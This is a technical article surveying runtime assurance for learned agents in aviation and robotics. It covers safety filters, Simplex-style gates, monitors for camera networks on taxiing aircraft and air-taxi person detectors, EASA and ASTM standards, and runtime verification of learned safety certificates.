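Learned agents may also depend on a filter in a way that a test pilot would not. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, some with a filter and some without, and tested them both ways. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. In a pendulum test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), where the agent learned which command to give but not how long to hold it, the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps. Dependence doesn't invalidate the proof, but it does mean that the system spends much more time at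 the edge of the safe set, where an error in the model matters most.

Published accounts of learned agents flying the X-62 describe a different arrangement. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, a system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in a programme that put AI agents into dogfights against crewed F-16s, and says the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours. However, the last fallback is the safety pilot, and no proof covers what the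 pilot will do.

More recent flights come closer to the missing test. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes 27 intercepts that an AI agent flew on the X-62 in April 2026. A parallel experiment used another company's agent to evaluate updated constraints against exceeding limits set by operators. The article gives no results for those constraints and does not mention Guardrails.

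### What the guarantee rests on

The aircraft model is simplified. It has eight variables and treats the jet as a point that always moves where its nose is pointing, in still air. In the example above, the jet needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to the fence. A wind of 20 metres per second towards the fence would carry it some 370 metres further in that time, which the simulation would not include. Repeating the simulation corrects only for drift that has already happened. Singletary and colleagues reply that simplified models are normal in flight control and that filters built on much cruder ones have worked on drones and walking robots. They also cite theory that extends such guarantees to the full system. This is good evidence that the method tolerates some error, but how much it tolerates has to be established for each aircraft.

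The simulation is a small source of error. A computer checks the simulated turn at a finite number of moments, and Hobbs and colleagues note that this does not strictly prove the aircraft stays within its limits between those moments. They consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes, and engineers can use shorter time steps or add a margin.

Guardrails also depends on accurate measurements of the aircraft's state. If the altimeter reads 300 feet too high, Guardrails will enforce a floor that is 300 feet too low. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, observes that guarantees of this type assume either that the measurement is correct or that its error is random and bounded, but an attacker's interference need not be random or bounded. One remedy is to plan for the worst position consistent with the sensor readings. *Runtime Safety Filtering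 for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) does this for drones with unreliable satellite positioning by giving the learned agent a worst-case view of the traffic around it. The drones slow down earlier and more often, sometimes unnecessarily, which can lengthen their flights.

The backup has to keep the jet safe indefinitely. A jet that has turned away from a single straight fence can keep flying, but inside a closed area it would eventually reach the opposite side, so the backup would have to end in something like a holding circle. The September tests also did not include a minimum distance to other aircraft, so the simulated turn could count as safe and still lead into one. Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work, with an evasive manoeuvre as the backup.

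Finally, someone has to express each limit as a function of the state. That is easy for heights, distances and forces, but much harder for a rule such as "attack only the aircraft you were sent to intercept", because the model's state does not include which aircraft that is. Even simple limits can be missing. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow.

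The team also acknowledges that Guardrails became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and so restricted the pilot more than necessary. The bouncing is harder to fix, because a blending rule that hands over control more decisively would reduce it but leave the pilot with less authority near the limit, and the team had prioritized that authority. A learned agent has no comparable claim to a share of the controls, so the more decisive rule could be a reasonable choice for an AI pilot.

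### When nobody has a verified backup

A level turn is a manoeuvre that engineers understand thoroughly. For many machines nothing similar exists, and the objection to the whole Simplex family is that it moves the difficulty from the agent to the fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, accept the objection. If the motion or the limits are nonlinear, they write, there is no direct way to construct a trusted backup. Their answer is to check each plan that the backup produces and leave the backup itself unverified. At every step:

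1. The agent proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup planner, which may be a neural network, extends this command into a full plan that should end in a condition the machine can maintain forever.
3. The gate simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the gate stores it in place of the old plan.
4. The machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the plan that passed earlier. By induction, the machine stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the gate never accepts an unsafe one, even if the agent and the planner are both wrong. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the agent's commands always go through if the agent proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan.

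Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The backup planner used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, which they extended to larger groups. The gate required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
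|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced wide detours, while the gate let the aircraft fly nearly straight. With fifteen, the aircraft circled in something like a roundabout, a pattern nobody had programmed.

A margin of half a foot is possible because the simulated aircraft behave exactly as the gate predicts. With real aircraft, the gate would have to allow for wind and sensor errors by computing every state the aircraft might reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds for seven simple robots, but they describe such calculations as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems. Even without this uncertainty, the check could take too long. Their simulation ran 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan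 for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, and the gate chooses a new command every two seconds. Parallel processors would help. Black-Box Simplex thus removes the need for a verified backup, but it depends more heavily on an accurate model because the check has to run during the flight.

### Retraining the agent after an intervention

In the original Simplex design, a backup takes over when the agent proposes a dangerous command, and it stays in control until someone switches the agent back on. If the agent returns unchanged, it may make the same mistake again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the agent while the backup is in control.

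During that time the agent runs in "shadow mode", proposing commands that the machine does not carry out. A simulation works out where each command would have led one step later. If the backup could not have recovered from there, the agent receives a large penalty. Otherwise it receives a reward or penalty based on how well the command serves the task. A learning algorithm adjusts the neural network after every step. The agent gets control back once the machine is far enough from danger, or once a simulation shows that the agent would not trigger the gate again soon.

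The penalty is essential. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained some agents without it, replacing each dangerous command with the backup's safe one and having the agents learn from that. In testing, all 1,000 of these agents' runs ended in a dangerous command. Agents penalized for their own dangerous commands produced none in 1,000 runs. An agent that learns only from corrected commands gets no signal that its own were dangerous, which may also help explain why agents come to depend on filters.

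In a larger test, a simulated rover drove to a target among twelve obstacles. The gate intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining steps. Phan and colleagues then compared the network before and after retraining on the same 1,000 starting positions, without the backup. The number of runs with a dangerous command fell from 100 to 8, and the number reaching the target rose from 865 to 970. Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations where the agent fails.

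Eight failures in 1,000 runs is still far too many for an agent without a gate, and the obstacles were in the same places as during training. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas with a deliberately undertrained agent. Before retraining, it gave a dangerous dose of insulin in all 1,000 test runs, and afterwards in none. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is evidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent for patients like the simulated one. The gate therefore has to stay, along with a backup that engineers have verified in advance. The backup for the pancreas is to switch off the pump, but this cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so the gate has to block an overdose before the pump delivers it.

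## Camera networks in aircraft, guarded by several monitors

Guardrails takes the aircraft's position as given and checks where the pilot's commands would lead. Many other learned components in aviation estimate from camera images where the aircraft is or what lies below it, and a pilot or another program acts on the estimate. An equation of motion can't show that such an estimate is wrong. A monitor needs either separate evidence about the same thing, such as a satellite position, or some sign that the network is unreliable on that image. The monitors in a taxiing system from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, mainly use separate evidence, while those in a person detector from the German Aerospace Center have to rely on the image and the flight conditions.

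### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the taxiing demonstration. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and the steering follows that estimate. The aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway and should not stop on a runway unnecessarily. Collins Aerospace and its partners, including Stanford University, built the system on a Boeing taxiing platform, with partial funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

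Under DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, developers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They write tests from the requirements, then look for code that no test reaches, because it may do something the requirements don't call for. This search doesn't help with a neural network, since nothing in its code corresponds to a particular requirement. Cofer accepts that the network may have unintended behavior and surrounds it with monitors that should keep that behavior from affecting safety.

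Three of the monitors estimate the same distance from the centreline by other means. The preferred monitor adds up velocity readings from satellite positioning. A computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when the satellite signal is missing or has the larger error, and it occasionally corrects the satellite monitor's position. The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best earlier estimate, and takes over only when the other two are unavailable.

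This order makes sense because errors also accumulate. For example, after one minute, a constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the satellite estimate off by 3 metres, while a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the inertial estimate off by 18 metres. The inertial monitor can therefore bridge only short gaps.

A selector continually picks the monitor that assigns its own estimate the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. While the aircraft is near the centreline, the manager commands "normal" and the network steers freely. It orders "slow" or "halt" if the aircraft or its predicted stopping point is too far from the line. Like the drone's gate, the manager has to act before the violation. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter and gives the network time to improve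 its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the aircraft often doesn't need to stop.

The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the programs are correct. The proofs cover the programs' logic but not the accuracy of the measurements they receive. If the satellite monitor reports an error of half a metre when the real error is 5 metres, the selector correctly selects that monitor, the contingency manager correctly orders "normal", and the aircraft runs off the taxiway. Using different kinds of sensor reduces this risk. Glare could cause errors in both the computer-vision monitor and the network, because both use camera images, but it does not affect satellite or inertial readings.

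To test the system, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. In one run the network steered without the monitors, and in the next the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. They also intervened when a network trained only on afternoon images steered at noon. Cofer presents these as individual runs and gives no failure rates. The runs show that the monitors can catch the kind of fault the team anticipated, but not how often they would miss one.

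### A confidence monitor that lets the aircraft go again

A fourth monitor checks whether the network's current input resembles its training data. Cofer uses it to permit recovery after a temporary "slow" or "halt", rather than to stop the aircraft whenever the images look unfamiliar.

That is a sensible place for the least reliable monitor, because neither kind of mistake it can make takes the aircraft off the taxiway as long as one of the position monitors is working properly. If it wrongly accepts an afternoon image as familiar, the aircraft sets off again, and the position monitors can stop it again. If it wrongly rejects a familiar image, the aircraft waits longer than necessary.

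Cofer also questions whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because other instruments measure the distance from a line and braking is a simple fallback. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a later centreline tracker that combines a camera network with a monitor that checks for conditions such as dirt or blurred images. When performance drops, the system switches to another neural network or to a conventional controller, which is a more ambitious fallback than braking.

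### A person detector for air taxis

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) describes a neural network that checks for people on an air taxi's landing pad, which satellites can't do. The network uses images from a downward-facing camera. If it finds anyone, the aircraft must go elsewhere instead of landing.

The team distinguishes two sets of limits. The operational domain is the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. The operational design domain is the narrower range for which the engineers designed the learned component.

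| | Aircraft's limits | Network's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 metres | 20 to 50 metres |
| Speed | 0 to 15 metres per second | 0 to 10 metres per second |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

A person covers fewer pixels when seen from higher up. Speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera changes a person's outline. A geofence also keeps the aircraft over one airfield with a plain background, because trees, streets and cars would make the task harder. Torens and colleagues set the network's limits using the available training data and their engineering judgement.

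The lower height limit is a drawback for a landing aid because every landing passes through the last 20 metres, where the network's results no longer count. The pilot would have to spot anyone who walks onto the pad then.

The monitors for these limits are simple because they compare readings with fixed numbers. The height monitor takes the aircraft's altitude from satellite navigation and subtracts the ground level shown on a terrain map. Another monitor starts a timer at each waypoint of the planned route. As with the delivery drone, the deadline turns "eventually reach the next waypoint" into a requirement that a monitor can check. On a test flight, the timer ran out before the aircraft reached the fourth waypoint.

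### Comparing images with the training data

Even at the right height and speed, an image may be useless because the lens is dirty or the light is poor. The team therefore added a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. It doesn't try to understand the image. It computes four numbers, which Torens and colleagues chose after interviewing experts on environment perception:

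- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels.
- Saturation measures how strong the colours are, which haze reduces.
- Entropy stands in for contrast. It equals −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey value *i*. An evenly grey image has an entropy of 0, and an image that contains all 256 grey values equally has the maximum, 8.
- The edge value is the share of pixels at which a filter finds a sharp change in brightness.

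Fixed limits on these four numbers remove images that are extremely dark or blurred. The team also computed the numbers for every training image to find out what is unusual for this particular network. A new image fails if too few training images had similar values to trust the network on it.

Checking each number separately can miss an unusual combination. To catch these, the team uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the training average and accounts for which numbers normally rise and fall together. Suppose brightness and edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.5. If it is 1.5 above on brightness and 1.5 below on edges, the distance is about 6.7, even though each number is still only 1.5 standard deviations from its average.

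Someone still has to choose the distance at which an image fails. A strict cut-off should remove more images the network gets wrong, but it also leaves the aircraft without a person detector more often. A safety switch treats the network's output as trustworthy only if the flight conditions are within the limits and the image passes.

### Twelve flights and a strip of tape

The team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times at Cochstedt in Germany in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. On some flights they deliberately broke the network's limits by flying at a height of 10 or 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and marked the 684 figures in them by hand.

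Over all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct (a precision of 0.74), and it found 51% of the mannequins (a recall of 0.51). When Torens and colleagues counted only images within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

This large difference supports the choice of limits. But the scores rose because the calculation left out images on which the network did badly, not because the network improved. In flight, the pilot would have to manage without the network in those conditions.

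On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so the flight monitors detected nothing wrong. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also much the same as on other flights. Only the edge value distinguished the blurred images. It was at most 0.01 in those images and at least 0.1 in the others, so any threshold between these two numbers separates the two groups perfectly.

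The gap is wide partly because three layers of tape blur an image heavily. A thinner film might produce values in between, and a different fault might not affect edges at all. The team also knew the origin of the recorded images it analysed, and it concludes only that detecting blur this way "might be feasible". Still, the test is a good argument for using several statistics, since three of the four would have missed the fault.

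### Familiar images can still produce wrong answers

Inside the limits, the network still missed 13 of every 100 mannequins. Some of these misses may come from the tape flight, which the limits on height, speed and camera angle don't exclude. Others may be detections with badly placed boxes, which count as misses but would still stop the landing. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the hand-drawn box around the person is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

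Torens and colleagues also point out that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds and check the pad repeatedly, because the network can process up to 15 images per second. If each image gave an independent 13 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of missing a person in all ten of ten images would be about one in 700 million. But successive images of the same pad are nearly identical, so a person in a grey coat on grey concrete may be as hard to find in the tenth image as in the first.

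The image monitor can't help here, because it doesn't measure whether the network is right. Its four numbers describe the whole image, which has about 1.2 million pixels. A person on the pad who covers 30 by 30 pixels takes up less than a thousandth of the image, so the numbers hardly change, and the monitor would give the same result as for an empty pad.

At best, a familiar input means that the error rate from earlier tests still applies. If the network misses 13 per cent of people in images like these, it will go on missing about 13 per cent of them without any monitor raising an alarm. That rate is an average over many images, so it gives no assurance about a particular landing. The network may also find everyone in an image that the monitor rejects.

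Another design checks the answers themselves. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, work on aircraft collision avoidance, where a huge table already lists the correct advice for each situation it covers. They train a network to reproduce the table in much less memory, compare the two entry by entry, and store corrections for the entries the network gets wrong. In the best designs, the network reproduces at least 97 per cent of the entries. During flight, the stored corrections override the network, so the combined system agrees with the table on every listed situation, but situations between the listed ones need a further argument. Nobody can write such a table for camera images, because there are far too many possible images and no list of the right answers.

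When the person detector reports someone who isn't there, the aircraft doesn't land, which is safe as long as it has somewhere else to go or a pilot to ask. Torens and colleagues warn that false detections can also become unsafe, for example if an attacker causes them in several places at once. When the detector misses a person, the landing is immediately dangerous, so its recall of 0.87 matters more than its precision of 0.96 for protecting people on the ground.

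### What the standards require

ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes essentially the Simplex pattern, with a switching threshold that the designers fix in advance. Torens and colleagues describe this as an alternative route to certification for functions that nobody can prove safe before deployment. Cofer, writing about the 2017 version, says the long-term aim is for the US aviation regulator to accept the monitors as sufficient, so that developers can keep changing the network without having the aircraft recertified.

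The guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, is broader. Its concept paper on machine learning, in the second issue, tells applicants to design systems that can monitor four things:

- whether the inputs are within the limits for which the component's performance is guaranteed, in both range and distribution;
- whether the outputs are within their own limits;
- how confident the component is in its output;
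- whether that confidence is high enough.

Applicants must then decide whether they need an extra protective layer, such as an output monitor that disables the learned component and switches to a conventional backup. The agency allows this layer to make up for gaps in explaining the network or in the evidence about its training, but not for an incomplete safety assessment.

The protective layer may also have to be independent of the learned component. In the German test system, the network and its monitors ran on one computer, so a single crash could have stopped both. The image monitor and the network also shared a camera. If that camera froze and kept sending a clear picture of an empty pad, all four image statistics would look normal. The height and position monitors have some independence because they use other sensors, but those sensors can't detect people. Learned monitors may also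 share training data with the network.

EASA will at first accept learned components only in applications that avoid the highest levels of criticality, which are the top two levels for aircraft equipment. Torens and colleagues did not carry out the full safety assessment needed to determine whether a person detector could qualify.

They identify several gaps in the ASTM standard:

- It has little to offer on checking a network's inputs beyond testing whether data are consistent and cleaning them up.
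- It leaves designers to decide where the warning and switching thresholds should lie and how the switch should happen.
- It gives too little guidance on how the architecture fits the usual process for certifying aircraft systems, in which the severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous the development must be.

EASA's guidance also leaves open whether a network may resume work after the backup has taken over. If it may not, a single bad image could end its use for the rest of the flight, but allowing it to resume could make the system switch back and forth between the network and the backup. Cofer's confidence monitor is one answer to this problem.

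The German project acknowledges a more basic gap, which is that its monitors were not connected to the autopilot. They marked up a video for an operator on the ground, so in the terms used here they were monitors and not gates. The planned fallback is a pilot, who would see the camera image, a warning light and a count of recent images outside the limits. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The pilot needs time, training and a realistic task. The twelve flights did not test whether a pilot would notice a person the network had missed.

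### Unfinished rules

European rules for AI in aviation were still in draft in September 2026. EASA published its first regulatory proposal in November 2025, which would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI under the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

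In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent. A fallback that depends on a pilot watching a video would not suit operations where the user is absent.

The joint industry standard for aircraft systems with machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, the two bodies responsible for the standard, SAE International and EUROCAE, were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in August 2026.

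*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for the operational design domain but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. The agency's conference paper suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect drift in the data after deployment, which is itself a statistical problem. Nobody has yet set a limit on how many people the person detector may miss, or specified how strict the image monitor's cut-off must be.

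## A learned safety certificate checked during operation

The delivery drone's barrier certificate came from a formula for stopping distance. Engineers may have no such formula for machines with more complicated motion, so researchers train a neural network to serve as the certificate, often together with the network that controls the machine. Training doesn't prove that the certificate is valid. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a learned certificate while the machine runs, and only in the states the machine could reach next.

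### Training a certificate

The learned function *B* must meet the same three conditions as the drone's *h*: it is zero or more at the start, it is negative in every unsafe state, and it never falls faster than the permitted rate. During training, a program samples many states and penalizes the network wherever a condition fails. A network with no penalty on a million samples may still violate a condition somewhere between them.

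### Why a complete check is expensive

Henzinger and colleagues use a grid to explain how much computation it takes to check every state. Suppose the state has *d* variables, each between 0 and 1, and the quantity being checked changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. A program can check it to a precision of *c* by testing points spaced *c*/*L* apart, which takes about (*L*/*c*)^*d* points for the whole state space. A single trace is a line, however many variables there are, so a trace about as long as one side of the space takes only about *L*/*c* points.

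If *L*/*c* is 100, checking the trace requires 100 points. Checking the whole space with six variables requires a trillion points, which takes about 12 days at a million points per second. With eight variables, it takes 317 years at the same rate.

The actual saving is smaller than in this comparison, because nobody knows the trace in advance. The monitor has to check a region around the machine's likely path, and that region has as many dimensions as the state space. If it covers a tenth of each variable's range, it contains a million grid points with six variables and 100 million with eight. With six variables, the check still takes one second instead of 12 days, but computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

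Some verifiers avoid grids by dividing the state space into pieces on which *B*, a ReLU network, is linear and therefore easy to analyse. Each neuron in a ReLU network passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the whole network is linear wherever the same neurons are active. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) checks only the pieces along the boundary where *B* equals zero. For a spacecraft with six state variables, a network with four layers of eight neurons had more than 6,000 such pieces. Training that penalized unnecessary pieces reduced the number to 627.

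A newer method handles larger networks and other kinds of neurons (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*). Its test problems have only two to four state variables, though, and one still required about 3 million regions and 36 minutes.

### Checking the region ahead

The monitor combines two programs. One computes an over-approximation, a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a short look-ahead time. The other is a verifier, which checks whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region. At each observation:

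1. The monitor reads the machine's current state.
2. It computes the region the machine could reach, using known limits on the agent's commands.
3. The verifier checks the certificate on that region.
4. If the check fails, the monitor warns and the fallback can take over. The warning is permanent, even if later checks succeed.

For ReLU networks, Henzinger and colleagues shorten the third step. The monitor expands the region one time step at a time. If the region contains no unsafe state by the end of the look-ahead, the monitor doesn't need the certificate. If it does, the monitor searches for a point where *B* equals zero between the current state and the unsafe state. It verifies the piece of the network around that point, then neighbouring pieces along the boundary, as far as the region extends. The machine would have to cross this boundary to reach the unsafe state.

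With the certificate, the monitor does not have to warn every time the region includes something unsafe. Such warnings would be frequent, because the region includes the results of commands the agent would never give.

Henzinger and colleagues state the third condition for the command the agent gives, but their monitor has no access to the agent's inner workings. A verifier could require the condition to hold for every permitted command, which is very strict. It could instead show that at least one permitted command satisfies the condition, as SEEV does. A gate would then still have to ensure that the agent's command satisfies it, like the drone's gate that corrected commands near the altitude floor.

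### How far ahead a slow checker must look

A check takes time, and the machine keeps moving meanwhile. Let ε be the interval between observations and *H* the safety horizon, the time the fallback needs. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if three assumptions hold:

- The computed region always contains the machine's true path.
- The verifier's answers are correct.
- Each check covers a look-ahead of 2ε + *H* and finishes in less than ε.

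"Sound" here means that a positive verdict at time *t* guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the machine's path until *t* + *H*. The proof is by induction from one observation to the next, and it assumes that someone has checked the first ε + *H* before the start.

Suppose a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and its monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. The monitor must then check 2.2 seconds ahead and finish each check in less than 0.1 seconds. If it observes the vehicle at 10.0 seconds, it checks the period up to 12.2. The result arrives by 10.1, and the vehicle relies on it until the next result arrives, by 10.2. At 10.2, the first result still covers the 2 seconds the vehicle needs to stop. The extra 0.2 seconds allow 0.1 for the computation and 0.1 for the wait until the next result.

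Now suppose each check takes 0.5 seconds, and the monitor starts a new one only when the last has finished. The vehicle is on course to reach a state at 12.3 seconds where the certificate fails. The check that starts at 10.0 seconds covers only the time up to 12.2, so it doesn't detect the failure. The next check starts at 10.5 and detects it, but the result arrives at 11.0. Both checks are correct, but the warning leaves only 1.3 seconds for a stop that takes 2.

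A slow checker can compensate by looking further ahead. If each check takes 0.5 seconds and checks run back to back, the look-ahead has to be 3 seconds. But a longer look-ahead also takes longer to check. If each extra second of look-ahead adds half a second or more of computation, extending it can't make up for the delay.

Henzinger and colleagues suggest running checks in parallel. If the monitor starts a new check every 0.1 seconds and each check still takes at most 0.5 seconds, about five run at once and a look-ahead of 2.6 seconds is enough. A slower supervisor can therefore give the same guarantee as a fast one, but it has to predict further ahead, where the region of possible states is larger.

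### A satellite approaching another

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying within a safe region along its line of sight. The state consists of three coordinates and three velocities, and the agent sets the thrust every 0.1 seconds. They first tried to verify four certificate networks completely with SEEV, then ran the monitor on 323 traces from random starting states.

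| Certificate network | Complete check with SEEV | Warnings, 4-second look-ahead | Warnings, 12-second look-ahead | Warnings, 20-second look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | invalid, 6 seconds | 5 | 68 | 181 |

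The monitor never warned about the two valid certificates, and it found flaws in the one that SEEV could not finish checking. The figures for that network are less certain, because the published counts of traces with and without warnings add up to only 306 at the longest look-ahead. SEEV rejected the largest network in 6 seconds because a single counterexample is enough to reject a certificate, while proving that no counterexample exists takes hours.

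The largest network's certificate was invalid, but 318 of the 323 traces still passed with a 4-second look-ahead. A certificate that fails in some states can still hold in all the states a particular satellite reaches, and the monitor allows it to be used in those states.

A longer look-ahead produces more warnings because it covers a larger region, which contains more places where the certificate fails. A warning does not mean that the satellite was heading for one of those places. By the theorem's formula, a 4-second look-ahead leaves 3.8 seconds for the fallback, and a 20-second look-ahead leaves 19.8. A machine with a slow fallback therefore needs a longer look-ahead and will produce more warnings, some of them unnecessary.

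Checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network, within the satellite's 100-millisecond control interval. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, and an average cannot establish that. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor has to verify many pieces. A late warning would also do the most harm there. They add that the fallback may not react in time if the machine is already close to leaving the certified region.

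### Repairing a certificate with its own failures

Engineers can also use the states that fail a check to retrain both the controller and the certificate. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes a way to do this without the equations of motion, with only a system or simulator to run. The monitor tests the certificate's conditions at each observed state, using two successive observations to estimate how fast *B* is changing. The learning program then retrains the networks on the states that failed, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more failures.

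A second version of the monitor estimates how soon the machine could violate a condition if it accelerated as hard as possible, and can warn in advance.

One test used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks, and tested them on 50 more runs.

| | Time outside unsafe states | Time with *B* at zero or more | Time meeting the third condition |
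|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Retrained only on unsafe states | 96.61% | not reported | not reported |
| Retrained on certificate failures too | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |

Monitoring the certificate also helped the controller. A simple monitor that flags only unsafe states collected 878 examples and the certificate monitor collected 548, but retraining on the simple monitor's examples improved safety less. Yu and colleagues point out that a simple monitor reacts only after a violation, so it misses earlier states from which a violation is already inevitable.

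The repaired certificate is still not a proof. It violated the third condition more than 9 per cent of the time, and the drone spent 0.87 per cent of its time in unsafe states, or about one second in a two-minute run. Yet *B* was never negative. If these figures come from the same runs, as they appear to, the repaired certificate classified the drone as safe even when it was in an unsafe state. Yu and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee that repaired controllers are correct. A repaired controller could even be worse than the original, though they never observed this. A cycle that ends without failures shows only that the monitor found none in the runs it observed.

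Certificates can also help with requirements that no finite trace can refute, such as settling at a destination. One such certificate is a Lyapunov function, whose value must keep decreasing until the machine reaches its goal. A monitor can detect when the value stops decreasing. Yu and colleagues used 25,000 monitored runs to repair a Lyapunov function for the drone. The repair raised the share of time that the value was decreasing as required from 83 to 91 per cent.

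A repair can carry a guarantee if engineers know the machine's equations of motion and verify the new certificate before using it. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) make such a repair when a new, permanent obstacle appears. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside, they first adjust only the last layer of the certificate network, which is a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. If that problem has no solution, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both networks within the box. Finally, they verify that the machine can cross safely between the old and new certificates.

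The method succeeded for all five obstacles in each of four simulated tasks, while retraining everything from scratch usually didn't succeed within its two-hour limit. Most later repairs took about 10 to 90 seconds, but the first repair for a pendulum took more than 15 minutes. A moving machine can't wait that long for a decision, so it needs a faster monitor or a fallback in the meantime. The proof also assumes the machine's sensors have located the whole obstacle.

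### Trust moves to the model of motion

The look-ahead monitor doesn't require the agent or the certificate to be trustworthy in advance. Retraining can ruin the certificate, but the verifier tests the new version on the region ahead and warns if it fails there, so engineers don't have to show that the old evidence still applies.

They do have to trust the over-approximation. Suppose the monitor assumes that a satellite's thrusters can accelerate it by at most 0.1 metres per second squared. Over 20 seconds, the thrusters can then shift its position by up to 20 metres. If a faulty valve doubles the thrust, the shift can reach 40 metres, and the verifier may correctly approve a region that the satellite has already left. The rendezvous experiment gives little evidence about such errors, because it used a simplified, linear model of orbital motion and the monitor predicted the satellite's path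 from the system's model.

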